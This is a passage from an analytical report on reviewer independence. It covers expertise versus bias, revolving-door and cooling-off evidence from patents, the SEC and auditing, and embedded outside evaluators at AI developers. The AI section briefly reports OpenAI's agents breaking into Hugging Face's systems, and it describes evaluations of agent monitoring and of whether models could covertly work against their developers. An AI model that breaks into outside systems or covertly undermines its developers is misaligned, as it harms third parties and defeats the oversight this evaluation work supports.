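Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the link between an application's quality and its success was also over 50% stronger when a permanent member knew the applicant's area.

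Li then estimated what would happen if committees treated these applicants like any others, which would remove both the reviewers' bias and their expertise. In the 2013 draft, the estimated loss was 2% to 3% of the quality of funded research, measured by later citations and publications. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%. The published abstract cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

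### What this implies for excluding insiders

A moderate bias can do less harm than a lack of knowledge. Suppose a committee wants to fund applications worth at least 100 points, and a reviewer who knows the field well secretly adds ten points to every application in it. That reviewer will recommend some applications worth only 90 to 100 points. An impartial reviewer who understands the field poorly may reject an application worth 130 or recommend one worth 70. In Li's model, the knowledgeable reviewer's advantage disappears if the bias is too large, because the committee can't learn anything from the advice and ignores it.

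The 3% figure depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. Scientists tend to cite work in their own field, so a field may attract many citations partly because it is already influential. Li also worries that favouritism may discourage outsiders. A student at a rural university who sees a field run by people who know one another may decide not to enter it, and the scores of existing applicants would not reflect that loss.

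Reviewers can also know an applicant's work without knowing the applicant, and may have cited dozens of scientists they have never met. Li's results are a good argument against excluding reviewers because they understand the subject, but they are much weaker evidence about reviewers who have worked beside an applicant for years. An AI developer could bar the people who built a model from judging whether it is safe to release, while still using experts who had no part in building it.

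Subject experts do not always favour their own field either. *Tough Crowd*, by Krisch, describes a 2016 study by Gallo and colleagues in which the reviewers who knew the field best were often the harshest critics. The study also suggested that seniority can affect how experts judge work, so expertise may make reviewers stricter in some cases and more generous in others.

### Two arrangements at nuclear plants

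Nuclear power plants need reviewers with detailed technical knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at plants and limits how long each inspector can stay at the same plant. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite nuclear power among the industries that already use on-site assessments of the kind they propose for AI developers.

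It is harder to predict how much a new inspector would notice at a nuclear plant than at a restaurant. A resident inspector sees the plant day after day and may need that time to recognise when something is unusual. The 13% to 18% increase in Florida came from short visits to much simpler workplaces, so it would be a poor estimate of what a nuclear regulator gains from rotation.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, borrows staff from other plants to help with its reviews. These reviewers understand how a plant works but have no past decisions to defend at the one they are visiting, much like a scientist who reviews an application in their own field but has never worked with the applicant. Borrowed reviewers may still go easy on their hosts, since staff from the host plant could one day review their plant.

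The tenure limit and the borrowed reviewers are established practices, but that doesn't show that they improve safety. Researchers could measure the limit's effect by comparing what inspectors report just before and just after a handover, as Jin and Lee did for restaurants. They could also test whether INPO review teams with more borrowed staff find more of the faults that later cause trouble.

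## Former and future employers: evidence on the revolving door and cooling-off rules

Reviewers often later work for the organisations they reviewed, or for law firms that represent them. These jobs usually pay more, and the new employer gains someone who knows the rules and the people who enforce them. A reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason to impress the employer long before applying. Researchers disagree about whether this hope makes reviewers more lenient or stricter.

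### Going easy or showing skill

The capture or rent-seeking hypothesis is that reviewers go easy on organisations they would like to join. The rival hypothesis, which economists call human capital or schooling, is that reviewers enforce the rules more strictly to build and display their expertise. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) treats employers' reasons for hiring former regulators as crucial. An employer that wants someone to lobby old colleagues has little use for a person who antagonised the industry, but one that needs help with complex regulations may prefer a strict and knowledgeable enforcer.

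A lenient record before a job move does not prove capture. Companies may simply recruit people who were always lenient. A reviewer may also approve a company's work because it is good, and apply for a job there for the same reason. A strict record is ambiguous too, since able people tend to get both better results and more job offers. Researchers therefore look for evidence on which the two predictions differ:

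| What researchers compare | If reviewers court employers | If reviewers display skill |
|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer's decisions on the future employer and on others | Softer on the future employer | No softer on the future employer |
| Years with many job openings and years with few | More lenient when employers are hiring | More accurate or stricter when employers are hiring |
| How the decisions turn out later | Worse for the future employer | Better in general |

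Both predictions can hold for one person, who may do careful work in general and make an exception for a single company.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides unusually good data because one examiner decides each application. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about a million decisions made since late 2001 to the examiners responsible, and to the law firms that later hired some of them. Law firms file most applications on behalf of inventors, and the firm's name is on the cover sheet of every letter. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions but are busy and rarely look closely. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

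Examiners approved 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more applications from the firm that later hired them than from other firms. The average approval rate was 63%. The lower estimate compares each examiner's decisions on the future employer with their decisions on other firms, so general leniency cannot explain it. Examiners also could not have chosen the firm's easiest applications, because the office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit.

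The favoured patents were also weaker. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, a sign that examiners had held their future employers to a lower standard.

A patent examiner who deals with the same attorneys for years might come to like them, approve more of their applications and then join their firm. That would be familiarity and not a bid for a job. Three of Tabakovic and Wollmann's results point towards the job:

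- Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, by about five percentage points. These firms did not hire them but might have done.
- The favour shown to future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Friendship would not normally follow the labour market.
- Examiners who later left for law firms approved more applications from firms near their old university, where many of them hoped to live. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

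The university result also helps establish causation, since examiners had chosen where to study before they saw any firm's applications. The same pattern would appear if examiners merely avoided annoying possible employers, so these findings don't imply that firms and examiners made secret deals.

### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some later join the companies they rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which also became less informative. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

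Unlike the patent examiners, these analysts did not inflate ratings for the other companies they covered. A cooling-off rule that covers only the reviewed party might therefore work better for credit analysts than for patent examiners, who were also lenient toward other firms in the same area.

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied analysts who rated bonds backed by bundles of loans. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts' accuracy improved when their chance of getting a job at a bank rose. These results support the human capital hypothesis. But ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, reports that in Kempf's data, analysts who were about to join a bank began to do worse at rating that bank's bonds in their last year at the rating agency Moody's.

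The prospect of a bank job seems to have made these analysts better at their work in general, but being about to join a particular bank made them worse at judging it. A long cooling-off period might remove this problem, but it could also weaken the general improvement.

### Government lawyers and bank supervisors

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured strictness by the damages collected, whether prosecutors brought criminal charges alongside the SEC's case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive in person. They did not count wins because 93% of cases ended in a settlement, which could reflect either toughness or weakness.

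SEC lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but their cases did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm in the top quarter for such work, rather than an average one, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

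There were also some signs of leniency. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Personal connections should be most valuable in these cases.

The SEC study mostly measured how strict lawyers were in general, not how they treated their future employer, so it does not contradict the patent study. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when a future recruit is tough on another firm's client, and may even gain, because tough enforcement brings it business. The public could also follow the SEC lawyers' cases, whereas hardly anyone checks an individual patent decision. Reviewers may try to impress future employers with their skill in visible work but do them favours when nobody else is looking, although neither study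 tested this directly.

The SEC data cover only cases that the SEC filed, so they would also miss an important kind of leniency, where a lawyer does a company a favour by never bringing a case. They also don't record what lawyers hoped for, so someone who wanted a private job but never got one counts as a person who stayed. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) likewise concentrates on how the study measured job incentives and strictness.

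The evidence on bank supervisors is less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people moved both into and out of bank regulation when supervisors were enforcing the rules intensively. If banks hired supervisors to reward leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was lax. The pattern suggests that experience of the rules becomes more valuable when regulators apply them strictly. But these are totals for whole states, which would not reveal a few supervisors who favoured particular banks.

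*Navigating the Revolving Door*, a 2025 study by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, found that senior American regulators who had moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly than colleagues who had not. This finding, too, concerns the regulators' work as a whole. Studies of how reviewers treated a specific future employer found a bias towards leniency, at least shortly before the move.

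### What the one-year bans cover

The United States has several one-year cooling-off rules that restrict different things. Most "revolving door" laws only stop former officials from representing someone before the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012). Bank examiners are one of the few groups who face a narrow ban on taking certain jobs.

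| Who must wait | What the rule prevents for a year | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors who worked on a listed company's audit (15 U.S.C. 78j-1(l)) | Their old firm may not audit the company if they have become its chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant, or hold an equivalent post | More junior jobs at the company, and any job there if the company changes audit firm |
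| Senior bank examiners with broad, continuing responsibility for one bank during at least two months of their final year (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)) | Paid work for that bank or a company that controls it, including as a consultant | Jobs at other banks, and any job for examiners with a lesser role |
| Federal employees whose basic pay reaches a set level (18 U.S.C. 207(c)) | Contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf to influence it | Taking the job and advising the new employer behind the scenes |

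The rule for auditors penalises the audit firm, which would lose its client, rather than the person who changes jobs. The SEC's regulations extend the rule to other posts that oversee a company's financial reporting. Rotation could open a gap in the rule for bank examiners, because an examiner whose agency moves them to a different bank eleven months before they resign can join the first bank immediately.

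These rules make the job less attractive by delaying it or limiting what a reviewer can do there, but they do not stop the reviewer from wanting it. A year's delay is a small part of a career. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, estimate the loss by assuming that officials start work at 23 and retire at 65. Someone who leaves government after 15 years then has 27 working years left, so a one-year delay takes up about 3.7% of them. Even that overstates the loss, because most former officials can work during the year as long as they do not contact their old agency.

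### Employees who turned down pay to avoid a ban

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied the federal cooling-off rule that applies above a set level of pay, which was $172,400 in 2021. If employees want to remain free to take private-sector jobs, unusually many should earn just below that level. They looked for such clusters in nearly 22 million payroll records from 2004 to 2021, each covering one employee in one year.

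The researchers estimated how many employees would have earned each salary without the rule, allowing for the natural clusters at the top of each pay grade, and compared this estimate with the actual numbers. Salaries clustered just below the rule's salary limit in 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and two bank regulators. When the researchers repeated the test with a false limit $20,000 lower, they found clusters in only two agencies.

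In the 33 agencies, about half of the employees who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the limit stayed below it, apparently by declining promotions and accepting smaller raises. They gave up as much as $6,400 a year on average across the agencies, or 7.4% of the average salary. Over their careers, they had earned more promotions and larger bonuses than similar colleagues, so they were not weak performers. Those who left government were more than twice as likely as the average departing employee to become lobbyists, although lobbying was rare in both groups.

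A short formula in the paper shows how much pay an employee should be willing to give up:

share of pay given up = λ × θ × τ ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is private pay relative to government pay, and τ is the share of the private career's value that the ban removes. The employee discounts future income at rate r, and pay grows at a yearly rate μ.

Suppose the chance of an offer is 10% a year and the private job is worth 1.5 times the government one. With a discount rate of 10%, pay growth of 4% and a loss of 3.7% from the ban, the employee should be willing to give up about 9% of current pay to avoid the ban. A two-year ban doubles both the loss and the amount of pay worth giving up, so a longer ban gives people a stronger reason to escape it.

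Staff in the US Congress responded in the same way. A 2007 law barred better-paid staff from lobbying their former employers for a year, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff moved to salaries below the threshold for the ban. PoliSciData's summary of the published article adds that those who stayed below the threshold were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more when they started. A ban based on pay mainly covers people who do not mind the restriction, since others can keep their salaries below the threshold. An organisation that wants to restrict a role should therefore define the ban by the role's duties.

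### Does a ban make reviewers stricter?

To learn whether a waiting period corrects the bias that job hopes create, researchers need to compare how reviewers behave with and without a ban. Evidence of the bias alone is not enough. A rule change at the SEC comes closest to providing this comparison. The federal ban applies to employees paid above a set limit, but SEC staff were exempt for about a decade, until April 2014. Their salaries clustered below the limit only after the exemption ended, which is strong evidence that employees were responding to the ban.

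Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared enforcement lawyers who earned up to $5,000 above the limit with those who earned up to $5,000 below it, from 2010 to 2017. After the ban began, lawyers above the limit became about 35 percentage points more likely to bring a case in a given year, relative to those below it. They also brought more contested cases and more fraud cases. The researchers conclude that the ban reduced leniency by making private jobs less valuable.

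That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. In the simplest version of the comparison, lawyers above the limit brought cases about as often as before, while those below it brought far fewer. The ban may have offset a general decline in enforcement among the first group, but the figures do not show that lawyers became stricter than before.

The share of lawyers below the limit also rose, from 64% before the ban to 94% afterwards. If those who most wanted a private job moved below it, the few who remained above would have looked stricter even if the ban had not changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers allowed for length of service, office and the number of colleagues competing for cases, but not for how much each lawyer wanted to leave.

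They also built a model to predict the effect of other policies:

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the number of people willing to work for government |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban in place of one year | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Doubling the expected cost of leniency to the official, through closer monitoring | −50% | −4.1% |

A longer ban has little effect in the model because people can stay below the limit, and those who do try to recover their lost pay by being more lenient. For the SEC, the model predicts that a two-year ban would slightly increase leniency.

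The 50% reduction from monitoring deserves little weight as a forecast, because it follows almost entirely from an assumption. The model assumes that an official who shows leniency l gains b × l and loses ½ × γ × l², where γ measures how closely someone is watching. The official's best choice is then l = b ÷ γ, so doubling γ halves leniency regardless of the payroll data. Still, monitoring has one advantage over a pay-based ban, because employees cannot avoid it by refusing a raise. The Gujarat experiment, in which repeat measurements were part of a package that made pollution auditors more honest, gives better evidence for checking people's work.

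Kalmenovitz and colleagues review other studies of bans, which have mixed results. Law and Long found that restrictions on American utility regulators temporarily lowered electricity prices for industry but did not affect prices for homes or shops. Strickland found that longer cooling-off periods did not significantly reduce the number of state legislators who became lobbyists. Cain and Drutman found that the 2007 law reduced moves into lobbying among the congressional staff it covered, but employers hired more of the staff it did not cover.

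Most of these studies measure job moves rather than the quality of decisions. A ban can also change who applies for the work. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures that had adopted such laws. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend a ban for patent examiners, partly for this reason. Examiners who later joined law firms granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except for those granted to their future employers.

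### Reviewing a former employer

A reviewer can also be biased towards an organisation they have left. Most of the SEC accountants who check listed companies' published accounts used to work for a Big Four audit firm, so they often review accounts that their old firm has audited. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used public records requests to trace the careers of more than 250 of these accountants and examined over 19,000 reviews.

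*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports how often SEC teams caught errors in accounts that companies later had to correct. Teams without a former employee of the company's audit firm caught the error 32% of the time, while teams with one caught it 16% to 19% of the time, depending on the team's size. An earlier version of the study put the difference at about 30%, so its exact size is uncertain, but both versions show a substantial gap.

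The teams with a connection asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they did ask, they were less likely to get the company to correct the error. In DeAngelo's terms, both detection and reporting were worse. The weaker questioning matches the part of IESBA's definition of familiarity about being too accepting of someone's work.

These accountants were not judging their old firm directly, and Toynbee notes in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that they had no financial stake in the result. But some may have hoped to return to the firm. Toynbee also mentions tax lawyers who left Big Four firms for the US Treasury, wrote rules that helped their former clients, and went back to the same firms with promotions. Self-interest could therefore explain part of the effect.

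The effect was strongest in the accountants' first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was also weaker among those who had worked elsewhere between the audit firm and the SEC. Both patterns suggest that old loyalties weaken with time away.

The SEC seems to have applied a short, informal wait. In their first year, accountants had a 3% chance of reviewing a company that their old firm audited. In their second year the chance was 25%, about what you would expect if the SEC ignored the connection and each of the four firms audited a similar number of companies. The wait therefore ended while the bias was still strong. The European Union's three-year wait for people who inspect their former audit firm is closer to the period in which the effect was strongest, and the American Accounting Association requires its members to wait five years before they review work from a former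 institution.

This is the best evidence on how long a cooling-off period should last, though it is indirect. The researchers saw the bias fade as people spent longer at the SEC, but they did not compare reviewers who had to wait three years with reviewers who had to wait one. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were no more lenient than other SEC lawyers. However, they did not separately examine cases in which a lawyer faced a former firm.

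A cooling-off period before joining a reviewed organisation mainly addresses self-interest, because it reduces what a reviewer can gain by pleasing a possible future employer but does not end any relationship. A bank examiner who must wait a year after resigning before joining the bank still works with its managers until the last day, and may still trust them too much. Cooling-off periods can also serve purposes unrelated to bias. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest including them in embedded evaluators' contracts to protect AI developers' trade secrets.

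A ban on reviewing a former employer addresses familiarity more directly because it keeps people away from former colleagues and methods while the old ties are strongest. It need not lose much expertise, since an SEC accountant who used to work for Deloitte can review companies audited by the other three large firms, and an evaluator who has left one AI developer could review another's models during the cooling-off period. But the ban does not address trust that develops after the reviewer takes the post.

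## Outside evaluators and secondees inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators work in their offices, beside the people whose work they judge. The open-ended postings started only in autumn 2026, too recently to show how evaluators' judgments change over time. So far, the evidence consists of the agreements' terms and a few published reports.

### From remote tests to desks in the office

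Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly without working inside the companies that built them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. Such tests show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how a developer uses the model in its own research, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved there.

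METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was one of the groups that ran these tests. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with them. METR still does some work remotely. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 using remote access to the model and some information from the company (METR, 2026). METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

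The first embedded assessment of an AI developer took place in March 2026. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues describe the visit as a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Anthropic fixed one of the problems the researcher found within 24 hours, but METR's public account mentions no agreed procedure in case Anthropic had declined to fix them.

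In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the evaluators could clear up questions about earlier drafts of their report. The material included roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. The evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credits. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

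These were short visits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

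OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will send researchers to help monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.
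- METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It also recently tested OpenAI's monitoring, and has provisionally agreed to do so again.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor in this first phase, which concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use.

OpenAI gives each group access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team has an end date and a defined task, which also limit how close it can get to OpenAI's staff. METR's team at Anthropic has neither, so it can learn more but also has more time to become attached to the staff there.

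### Who pays and who can redact

Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture seems to conflict with these criteria. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will embed staff to test Anthropic's newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

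When Anthropic announced the agreement, it acknowledged the problem and said that money from a shared pool or from government would be better, but that neither existed yet. The Gujarat experiment supports that preference, since pollution auditors became far more honest under a package that included payment from a central fund. Rotating Accenture's staff would not change the firm's income from Anthropic.

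Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer to buy an evaluation company resembles a job offer to an individual evaluator, but on a larger scale. A cooling-off period that binds individual employees would not cover acquisitions, so an agreement would have to restrict them separately.

Hosts also differ in how much they can remove from a report:

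| Evaluator and host | Staff | Length | Host's power over the published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Approves which non-public information METR may disclose |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team | 6 days | May redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | May redact only narrow categories agreed in advance |
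| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | May ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR published the results of the March visit in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers. The companies approved the disclosure of non-public facts, but METR wrote the report and did not need their permission to publish it. Under the October terms, which Sizov quotes, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions of, for example, customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

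Even without a veto, a company can redact so much that readers have little to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

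Under an unusual restriction, Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule gives evaluators a reason to back up what they hear with evidence that others could check, which would help any evaluator who later takes over. It also gives OpenAI some control over the informal knowledge that embedding evaluators is supposed to provide.

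### Closeness as a source of information

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously. A developer's models, tools and monitoring change so often that the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. A permanent team doesn't have to relearn the company's systems for each assessment, and it can check whether a fix still works months later. After an incident, it can start investigating at once because its members already have access and know where to look.

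The March visit offers some support for this. METR reported that one weakness it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A newcomer with excellent general skills but no such client-specific knowledge might have missed it.

Some of the most useful knowledge an evaluator can get comes from the staff who build safety systems, who know things that nobody has written down. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell on-site evaluators more in casual conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with their managers. An evaluator whom the staff like and trust will probably hear more of this. The contact that creates a familiarity threat therefore also raises the chance of detecting a problem, and a developer that limits contact to remove the threat will lose some of that benefit.

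Charnock and colleagues accept that long-term proximity could threaten evaluators' independence, and they suggest four remedies. Evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors, and disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. Their colleagues who are not embedded could also periodically review the findings. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to be particularly important because so few people have the necessary expertise that excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical.

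Charnock and colleagues' main recommendation, continuous assessment, is hard to combine with rotation between reviews. There is no gap between reviews to prompt a change of staff, so an evaluator could stay for years without anyone deciding that they should. A continuous posting therefore needs a time limit. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish at least quarterly, and the days after a report would be a natural time for a handover because the departing evaluator would have just set out the findings and open questions.

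Rapid change at AI companies reduces one drawback of rotation, the loss of detailed knowledge. What an evaluator knows about a monitoring system may be obsolete within months, and in the worked example for auditors, shorter service was better when knowledge became outdated. Knowing whom to ask and which official accounts to doubt probably stays useful for longer. A team of six could keep much of that knowledge by replacing one or two members at a time. This would also avoid the drop in quality found in audits where both signing partners left together.

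Having colleagues outside the host company review the embedded evaluator's work would keep that evaluator's knowledge in use and cost less than a second team, but getting evidence to the reviewers is difficult. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices and limits on taking copies off site. A reviewer who sees only the notes allowed off site cannot tell whether the embedded evaluator overlooked something in the rest of the material. Successors at the bank in India similarly had no records with which to check a loan officer's judgment. The reviewer would need to visit the host company, if only for a few days, to see the original material.

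Some security measures could also reduce closeness. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. Charnock and colleagues mention physical separation as a way to protect intellectual property, but people who work in a separate room also have fewer lunches and corridor conversations with the staff, so they would miss some informal information. That loss might be small for an evaluator who tests software, but it would be larger for one who needs to find out how managers make decisions.

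### The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, he gave METR as an example and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not fill that role. Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. It starts from METR's disclosures that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

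Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. In this view, METR's employees would be working among their own friends or their managers' friends. Gyges also raises three other objections:

- METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. METR's main links to philanthropy also lead back towards Anthropic. Its parent organisation received money from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive works there and is married to its president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges concedes having no proof that the funder meant the money for METR.
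- METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Rotation would help with few of these problems. The friendships are a familiarity threat. The free computing and the donors' investments create self-interest, and IESBA would classify the pressure on METR from possibly losing access as intimidation. The number of staff affects how much METR can examine but not its independence.

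How to address the friendships depends on how widespread they are. If a few METR employees have close friends at Anthropic, METR can assign those employees elsewhere. If the two organisations share a social circle, a replacement from METR will know many of the same people, and Anthropic would need a different evaluator, the equivalent of a new audit firm. METR's disclosure does not show which is true because METR did not name the staff or the companies where their friends work. METR could answer much of the criticism by stating whether anyone on the embedded team has a close friend at Anthropic.

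Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. METR had cautioned the public about a similar misunderstanding years earlier, when it said it had no formal oversight arrangements with AI companies. The terms Anthropic announced a month after Gyges's article answer another part of the complaint. They give Anthropic no veto, so it cannot quietly suppress a critical report, and ending METR's access after one was published would attract attention. But the terms do not address friendships, and bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

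METR's independence in appearance is weak by the accountants' test, because a reasonable outsider who knew about its social ties to Anthropic and the shared building would have grounds for doubt, however conscientious its staff are. Changing the evaluator would not necessarily remove the doubt. Accenture, unlike METR, takes a fee, and it is also a major customer. In the factory audits, payment by the factory or its agent was associated with a larger fall in recorded violations than the return of a familiar auditor was, which is a reason to worry at least as much about Accenture.

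### What METR's critical reviews can prove

Five weeks after Gyges's article, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and only slightly to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

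METR would not have published this review if it simply approved whatever Anthropic wrote, but the review cannot settle whether METR is too close to Anthropic. The reviewers were not embedded at the company and worked only from its internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the October announcement, so the review cannot show how daily contact affects an evaluator. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review of the text. This suggests that Anthropic tolerated criticism on this occasion, which is a separate question from whether METR is willing to criticise.

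The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what an equally expert reviewer with no friends at Anthropic would have written about the same document. Bias can soften a verdict without removing all criticism from it. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers still rejected many of those firms' applications, and researchers could detect the favour only by comparing about a million decisions. One review, or even five, is too few for such a comparison.

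METR made a second critical finding on 5 November, when it had much more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but it thought they had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. So greater access did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with its host. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times, and a small bias would be hardest to see in that agreement.

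The evidence leaves a lot of room for judgment. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted from the assessment of AI research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Unlike an accountant checking a stock count, an evaluator has no standard for deciding whether an ambiguous result is worrying, and readers who cannot see the result have to trust the evaluator.

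Familiarity would probably do the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous. In an experiment by Kachelmeier and van Landuyt, a brief friendly exchange made student auditors more lenient only when the evidence of an error was uncertain. Having two evaluators, one embedded and one not, separately judge the same ambiguous evidence would test METR's independence better than another critical report would. OpenAI's four agreements do not provide this comparison because each group examines a different subject.

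### What would change with a government employer

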